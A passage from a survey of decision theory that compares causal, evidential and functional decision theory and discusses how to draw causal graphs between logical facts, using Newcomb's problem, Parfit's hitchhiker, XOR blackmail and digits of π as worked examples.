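Like Demski's argument from experiments, these arguments constrain only beliefs about actions that the agent might take. A bet conditional on any other action is void, and the tiling assumptions also concern only the actions the agent takes. In XOR blackmail, a CDT agent that refuses and an EDT agent that pays can each be right about what follows from its own response.

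The possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less probable. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem one-boxes 1 per cent of the time against a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate for each action. One-boxing then has a causal expectation of $108,000 and a conditional expectation of $900,000, so the agent would pay up to $7,920 for a certificate on the difference. If it one-boxes once in a billion times, the certificate is worth less than a tenth of a cent. Demski suggests that agents with limited computing power may have larger and longer-lasting discrepancies between the two expectations for improbable actions, because they need only avoid losing too much.

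He also conjectures that some agents would test these discrepancies. If an agent cares about the long run and knows that no action is a trap, it has reason to try an action whose causal and conditional expectations differ widely, because it may learn that the conditional one is correct. This does not help an agent that is short-sighted or fears a trap.

If an action has probability zero, a bookmaker could try paying the agent to hold the certificate and then charging the agent to cancel it. The agent would rather take the action and pay to cancel than take it and keep the certificate, but it does neither, so it loses nothing.

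Taylor's conditional oracles supply conditional expectations for such actions, but this does not show that causal expectations must match them. One could require every CDT agent to be the limit of a sequence of CDT agents that take each action with nonzero probability, as in trembling-hand equilibrium. The arguments that the two kinds of expectation agree would then apply to every agent in the sequence. Demski concedes that this has force only if there is an independent reason for the requirement, and he offers none.

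## Drawing causal graphs of logical facts

An agent that acts on causal expectations needs a causal graph to compute them. In Newcomb's problem or a game between copies, some facts in that graph are logical, such as the output of the agent's own program. Experiments can reveal the direction of an arrow between physical facts, but nobody can make a program return a different output on the same input and watch what else changes, so the arrows between logical facts have to be determined another way.

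### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of its physical action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither influences the other. The calculators need not share a history, since humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours *subjunctively depend* on that function.

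Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not count as dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent computes the same function as the agent, so an FDT agent that imagines a different output also imagines a different forecast. With a predictor that is 99 per cent accurate, it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. It still smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because a lesion contains no model of the agent. If f(x) is the output of the agent's decision function on observations x, the rule is

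FDT: value of a = E(U | do(f(x) = a))

A CDT agent that makes a new observation conditions on it. An FDT agent instead changes which output it intervenes on.

This second difference matters in *Parfit's hitchhiker*. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift into town if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents would not pay once in town, because they would gain nothing by it, so the driver usually leaves them behind, and they lose $990,000 on average. An FDT agent pays, because the driver's judgement depends on what its decision procedure outputs in town. It loses about $11,000 on average, mostly from the one time in a hundred that the driver misjudges it.

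The difficulty is that f(x) has only one possible value. If the function returns "pay", then supposing that it returns "refuse" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* points out that FDT does not specify what else changes then. If you take the supposition literally, you can subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 is not equal to itself, and then that no number is. You could instead suppose that addition follows a different rule for some numbers.

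Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such impossible suppositions. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function, but the agent would then have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function behaves as if that function had changed, which raises the same difficulty. They also considered an operator that would give, for instance, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false, but did not know how to define it. They regard the problem as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about the falsity of conjectures that may well be true.

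Their rule therefore takes the graph as given. Judea Pearl has explained how to infer the arrows for physical causation from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable method for other subjunctive dependencies. They call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

### Decision rules in mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, restate FDT using a richer kind of graph. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its *mechanism*, which sets that variable's probability table. The mechanism of an action is the agent's decision rule. Newcomb's problem then looks like this, where R is the decision rule, A the action, K the predictor's way of forecasting, F the forecast and M the money:

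R → A → M

R → K → F → M

If o stands for the agent's observations, the three theories compute

EDT: E(U | A = a, o)

CDT: E(U | do(A = a), o)

FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

The FDT expression leaves out the observations. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the forecast, and CDT and EDT agents that see a full box take both boxes. An FDT agent ignores the full box when it chooses a rule, so it takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this choice to the agent ignoring what it sees, rather than to any special notion of causation. A version of CDT that chose rules in the same way would also take one box, using a graph with only physical arrows.

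FDT needs logical arrows when the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin with identical source code. Let S be the code and R′ the twin's decision rule. If intervening on R means changing the compiled program on the agent's own machine, the twin's program stays the same:

R ← S → R′

If it means changing how this code compiles everywhere, the twin's rule changes too:

R → R′

MacDermott and colleagues explain that a causal model must specify how to measure and intervene on each variable. They draw the arrow from R to R′ because they take the agent's own point of view, and they mention mutual causation as an alternative. The mechanised graph thus expresses FDT precisely but does not justify the logical arrow. For CDT, a randomised trial can in principle estimate the effect of an action, provided an outsider assigns the actions in a way the predictor cannot foresee. There is no such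 trial for R → R′, because no outsider can make one piece of code compile differently everywhere.

### Four ways to suppose a different output

Vivek Hebbar tries to fill this gap in *Operationalizing FDT*, which he posted on LessWrong on 13 March 2026. Before looking for arrows, he asks how an agent should use them. An ordinary CDT agent cuts the arrows into its action and then conditions on it. Forgetting everything downstream as well would make no difference, because the agent has not observed any of it yet. A logical graph allows the agent to observe something downstream of its decision. In Hebbar's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the graph is

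my algorithm pays → rescue → I am in town → utility

my algorithm pays → I hand over the money → utility

Being rescued is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. When the agent decides, it already knows that it is in town. It can therefore cut the incoming arrows or keep them, and remember downstream facts or forget them, which gives four possible *logical do-operators*.

| | Remember downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
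|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Pay: 999; refuse: 1,000 | Pay: 999; refuse: 0 |
| Keep incoming arrows | Pay: 999; refuse: 1,000 | Pay: 999; refuse: 0 |

(The values on the left assume that the driver is very slightly fallible. If she were infallible, an agent that remembered being in town could not consistently suppose that it would refuse.)

An agent that would remember its rescue when deciding whether to pay would refuse, so the driver leaves it in the desert unless it has committed to a policy in advance. If the agent instead forgets the rescue, it considers whether it would be rescued, and pays. Cutting the arrows into "my algorithm pays" makes no difference here because there are none.

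### Logical XOR blackmail

Cutting the incoming arrows does matter in *logical XOR blackmail*. Early in life, before hearing of any policy of ignoring observations, you find a proof that you will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money is not logically upstream of dying. Hebbar states that an agent that forgets downstream facts burns the money if it keeps the incoming arrows, but not if it cuts them.

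To see why, suppose a logical fact C settles both your decision and your death:

burn ← C → die

Suppose death has a utility of −1,000,000 and C is equally likely to make you burn the money and live, or keep it and die. An agent that leaves the arrows in place treats burning as evidence of survival, so it values burning at −10 and keeping the money at −1,000,000. An agent that cuts the arrow into "burn" gives death a probability of one half either way, so it values burning at −500,010 and keeping the money at −500,000. Forgetting facts downstream of the decision doesn't change these values, because neither C nor death is downstream of it.

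The result depends on where the proved sentence goes in the graph. One could instead treat it as a consequence of the two facts it mentions:

burn → proved sentence ← die

Now the sentence is the only link between burning the money and death. An agent that remembers the sentence infers that burning means survival, even after cutting every arrow into its decision. If the agent forgets the sentence, death becomes independent of burning. With a prior probability of 0.001 for death, it then values burning at −1,010 and keeping the money at −1,000.

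| Operator | Hitchhiker | Blackmail with a common cause | Blackmail with a common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and remember | Refuse | Keep the $10 | Burn it |
| Cut and forget | Pay | Keep the $10 | Keep the $10 |
| Keep arrows and remember (EDT) | Refuse | Burn it | Burn it |
| Keep arrows and forget | Pay | Burn it | Keep the $10 |

Only the operator that both cuts and forgets pays the driver and keeps the $10 in either graph. It would also refuse to pay in ordinary XOR blackmail, because it would forget the letter, which is downstream of the agent's response. It would likewise forget the oracle's announcement, so it would not spend $90 to put Gallow's decorative sticker on its own gift.

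Hebbar uses this operator in his best-guess version of FDT but is unsure that it is better than forgetting without cutting. Forgetting without cutting seems more likely to recommend cooperating with similar agents elsewhere that one cannot influence, which he finds attractive. He also doubts that logical XOR blackmail can arise. In the ordinary version, a trustworthy predictor's letter tells you that exactly one of the two things will happen, but his theory does not let an agent update on letters. It is hard to see how you could reach the same conclusion by pure logic if burning the money had no logical influence on your death. Someone who accepts the case might still keep the $10 for another reason, such as that they would have committed to doing so before finding the proof.

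### Three sources of arrows

The same operator yields different recommendations in different graphs, so an agent needs a way to find the right graph. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others. For example, "my algorithm one-boxes" causes "the predictor fills the box", not the other way round. He proposes to define the graph's arrows by conditional independence, meaning which facts stop carrying information about each other once one knows a third. He thinks he needs no other part of the idea of causality. His proposals apply to any logical facts, whereas the modal fixed points discussed earlier cover only the agent's own actions.

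One proposal draws the graph from the agent's model of the world. An agent with limited computing power needs probabilities for logical facts it has not worked out, and one can check these probabilities for conditional independence. The agent must still be uncertain about the facts, so if it already knows them, it has to rewind its model to an earlier state or erase the arguments that settled them.

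Another approach uses a logical inductor as the model. Its prices change from one stage to the next, so rewinding it means reading the prices from an earlier stage.

The remaining proposal does not require ignorance. It is based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(X), the length of the shortest program that prints a string X. Two strings share information if

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

is above zero, because one program can then print both strings more cheaply than two separate programs. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. Let L(A) be the length of the shortest proof of A. Two facts are connected if

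L(A) + L(B) − L(A and B)

is above zero, meaning that their proofs share some of the work. Since one can be confident of a fact without a proof, he would extend this to *heuristic arguments*, which support a conclusion without establishing it conclusively.

### Trying them on two digits

Let x be a distant digit of π and y an equally distant digit of √2, and consider three facts: whether x is odd, whether y is odd, and whether the product xy is odd. Intuitively, the digits determine the product:

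x odd → xy odd ← y odd

A reasoner that has not calculated the digits x and y treats them as independent, each odd with probability 1/2. The product is odd only if both digits are, so it is odd with probability 1/4. If the reasoner learns that the product is even, the probability that x is odd falls to 1/3. If it then learns that y is odd, that probability falls to zero. So the digits are independent at first but become dependent once the reasoner learns that the product is even. With only these three facts in the graph, this pattern requires both arrows to point into the product, as intuition suggests.

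Rewinding is essential because a reasoner that has calculated both digits gives every fact a probability of 0 or 1. No fact then carries information about any other, so a graph with no arrows fits perfectly.

Now replace the product with the sum. The sum x + y is even with probability one half, and remains so if one learns whether x is odd. Any two of the three facts are independent, but any two together settle the third. Three graphs fit equally well:

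x odd → x + y even ← y odd

x odd → y odd ← x + y even

y odd → x odd ← x + y even

The choice of graph matters if an agent's action depends on whether x is odd. If the agent supposes a different action, the sum changes and y stays the same in the first graph, while y changes and the sum stays the same in the second. A payoff that depends on y would then appear to depend on the agent's action only in the second graph. One might choose the graph to suit the question. For example, someone who knows the sum and works out y by subtraction could reasonably treat y as the result.

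Hebbar acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same distribution, but he expects that in realistic graphs, which contain many facts, some further dependence will usually settle the direction. For example, each digit has a 0.4 probability of being prime, because the prime digits are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The probability that x and y are both prime or both not prime is 0.52. It falls to 0.4 if x is prime and rises to 0.6 if x is not. The digits remain independent of each other, so the arrows must now point into the comparison. But extra facts do not always help. For instance, xy + 1 is even exactly when xy is odd, and conditional independence cannot determine which of these two facts is upstream.

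Using a logical inductor adds the problem of choosing a stage. If the stage is too early, the inductor has not yet learned that an odd number times an odd number is odd, so its prices show no connection between the digits and the product, and if it is too late, the inductor already knows the digits. For distant digits there may be a suitable stage in between, but a reasoner that understands addition well enough to connect 6288 + 1048 with other sums probably already knows the answer. Demski's early choice of a policy depended on a similar compromise. The order in which the inductor learns facts does not show their order in the graph either, since it might learn that xy is odd before it learns either digit.

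Shared proofs give correct connections in one case, when both digits are odd. If calculating a digit takes n lines, the shortest proof that xy is odd takes about 2n lines and includes both calculations. It shares n lines with the proof for each digit, while the proofs for the two digits share no lines.

The method works less well when x is even and y is odd. The shortest proof that xy is even requires calculating only x, so it has nothing in common with the proof that y is odd. The method therefore finds no connection between y and xy, even though y would have determined whether xy was even if x had been odd. The graph lacks an arrow that an agent needs to work out what would follow from a different x.

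Overlap is also symmetric, so finding a direction requires a conditional version of it. One would have to decide whether to take a fact or its proof as given. In the same case, if we take only the fact that xy is even as given, a proof that y is odd also shows that x is even, so the two proofs overlap. If we take the proof that xy is even as given, it already contains the calculation of x, so the two proofs no longer overlap.

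A commenter on *Operationalizing FDT* asked whether the method can recognise negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely. The reply was that a proof of A cannot make B harder to prove, since one can always combine separate proofs of A and B. Suppose the digit x is 2. The proofs that x is prime and that x is even share the calculation of x, but the probability that a digit is both prime and even is 0.1, lower than the 0.2 that independence would require. If x is 3, the proofs that it is prime and that it is odd share just as much, but the probability of both is 0.3, higher than independence would require. Overlap between proofs can therefore show that two facts are connected without showing whether the dependence is positive or negative, which the agent still needs to know for the probability tables in its graph.

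Hebbar combines these ideas in a practical procedure. The modeller guesses the graph intuitively, checks it against the conditional dependencies and revises it until the two match. If some facts are already known, the modeller rewinds the model or looks for overlap. Hebbar admits that a proper formal theory would remove the intuitive first step.

### Giving up ordinary updating

An agent that treats its decision as the output of a shared algorithm also has to be careful about what it learns from observations. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent that follows the self-indication assumption gives tails a probability of 2/3 on waking, because tails leads to two wakings. Suppose that at every waking it may accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. An FDT agent counts its decision as settling what it does at both wakings, so it expects to gain

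2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = $0.33

But the coin is fair, so the average result per experiment is

1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50

The agent has counted the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and once in the stakes, so it would accept odds of up to 4 to 1 even though it breaks even at 2 to 1. EDT has the same problem.

Hebbar knows of no elegant solution, so he has FDT adopt EDT's remedy of never updating on observations. The agent keeps its prior probabilities and chooses bets or policies that specify what to do after each observation. It can still update to some extent on logical arguments. For example, it can become confident that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 by doing the addition internally, but not by reading the answer from an external calculator. With the calculator, it has to rely on a policy for what to do when 7336 appears. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly". A commenter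 thought that giving up updating was no great loss, because they saw probabilities as only a simplification.

This remedy does not give FDT every result that its supporters might want. In *logical counterfactual mugging*, a predictor asks you for money if a logical fact turns out one way, such as a distant digit of π being odd. If the digit is even, the predictor rewards you, but only if you are the kind of agent that pays when asked. When you are asked, you know that the digit is odd. The digit is not downstream of your decision, so the logical do-operator does not remove that knowledge. An agent using Hebbar's FDT therefore refuses to pay, unless it is separately committed to following policies chosen before it knew the digit.

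Physical CDT can update in the ordinary way, but Hebbar rejects it, partly because of the best-of-three problem and a variant with an "impossible penalty". In the variant, pressing is free except that the agent loses $1 if exactly one of the three copies presses. The copies always act alike, so this cannot happen, but a CDT agent that expects the others not to press will refrain to avoid the loss. Hebbar concedes that FDT also considers impossible cases, though he finds its use of them more reasonable. One reader objected that Hebbar wants a theory to give the right answers for the right reasons, but his case against CDT consists of answers that he finds wrong.

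### Correspondences that an agent can test

*Pragmatic FDT* does not use logical counterfactuals. Its defenders don't need a general account of when two algorithms are the same, which critics of FDT consider impossible to give. William MacAskill raises this problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), with the example of a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a number exactly when ours does not. He thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the two run the same algorithm. Pragmatic FDT only requires that we can relabel one calculator's outputs to get the other's.

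The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that probably match its own decision process up to relabelling, using the ordinary ways of judging whether two programs compute the same thing, such as comparing code, trying many inputs and checking a predictor's record with randomised trials. If p is the probability that a match is real, the agent assumes the other process follows the agent's choice with probability p and otherwise behaves as CDT expects. It departs from CDT only if doing so raises its expected utility.

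In Newcomb's problem, an agent that would find the opaque box empty after two-boxing compares the $1,000 from two-boxing with an expected p × $1,000,000 from one-boxing, where p is the probability it assigns to the predictor having simulated it. It therefore takes one box if p is more than 0.1 per cent. If the predictor only reads a gene that correlates 99.9 per cent with two-boxing, no test would show the gene changing with the agent's decision, so the agent takes both boxes.

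MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice must change suddenly at some point as the imagined predictor becomes more sophisticated. Pragmatic FDT allows such changes, which occur where a useful match appears or disappears. The advice can even change back, since an agent clever enough to detect that it is in a simulation can take one box there and both boxes in reality, and so get $1,001,000.

An agent using pragmatic FDT still has to decide which correlations to treat as matches. For example, the two programs discussed earlier depend on the same digit of π, but one cooperates if it is even and the other only if it is 0, 4 or 8. No relabelling turns one program's output into the other's. The outputs could count as a partial match, or the digit could count as a common cause, like the gene. A theory of logical causality was supposed to settle this choice.

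### Choosing what to forget

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), Chris Leong instead argues that whether one decision depends on another is a matter of what the agent knows. Suppose two people can each choose A or B, and a predictor knows that both will choose A. One person learns only that the other will choose A, and so treats that choice as fixed. The other learns only that both will make the same choice, and so treats the two choices as linked. Both pieces of information are true, and the two people can use the same decision procedure.

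Leong would consider only possibilities that are consistent with the agent's information. If only one option remains, the modeller erases information until there are more. An agent that sees a full box in transparent Newcomb must be a one-boxer if the predictor is perfect. Once the modeller erases the contents of the box and the agent's choice, two histories are consistent with what is left: the agent sees a full box and takes it alone, or sees an empty box and takes both. The agent does better in the first. Likewise, an agent in the 5-and-10 problem can forget that it maximises utility and compare strategies that take the $10 with different probabilities, without ever supposing anything false about its own code.

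It can be hard to know how much to erase. Suppose that one-boxing leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, and two-boxing to a choice between nothing and $10,000,000. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it no longer knows what it would choose later, so neither present option has a definite value. Leong solves this by comparing whole policies that cover all the choices. The operator that forgets downstream facts is one rule for what to erase, but it requires a graph of logical facts. Leong's account needs no graph but is only informal. He suggests that if no erasure leaves consistent alternatives, there is no decision problem to solve.

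### When unaffected facts settle the choice

Similar difficulties arise without any mathematics if the past and the laws of nature determine what an agent does. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and your payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together determined that you would keep it down. You are certain that the past and the laws determine everything.

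| | Keeping it down was inevitable | It was not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You don't influence the past or the laws, so CDT holds the column fixed and recommends raising your arm, which pays $9 more in either column. But if you raise it, you are certain to be in the right-hand column and lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, you are in the left-hand column and gain $1. Ahmed and Kment both conclude that you should keep it down.

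The standard way to suppose that you raise your arm is to hold the past fixed and allow a small violation of the laws of nature. One could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly, but Kment constructs a second bet that defeats that version too. When a program's output is predetermined, FDT supposes that a mathematical fact is different.

Kment's agent evaluates an option by what happens in possible worlds where it takes that option and every fact unaffected by its decision is as it actually is. It also assumes that the option is compatible with those facts. The agent should therefore use EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine its action, and CDT on the assumption that they do not. It then averages the two values, weighted by how likely it thinks each assumption is.

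Suppose that the EDT values have the same weight w for both options in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. One-boxing is better by $979,000 under EDT and worse by $1,000 under CDT, so the agent takes one box if

$979,000 · w > $1,000 · (1 − w)

or if w is above about 0.001. Kment accepts that his account disagrees with standard CDT in some Newcomb problems. It also requires him to restrict the dominance principle that favours two-boxing.

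A deterministic program's code and input determine its output, and in the usual problems the program's choice affects neither. Under Kment's account, a program that knew this would follow EDT. Even without any arrows between logical facts, it would take one box against a predictor that had read its code, and it would cooperate with an exact copy. It would also burn the $10 in logical XOR blackmail. Once it had worked out its own output, it could no longer treat any other output as compatible with its code, so it would again have no way to evaluate the actions it was not going to take.
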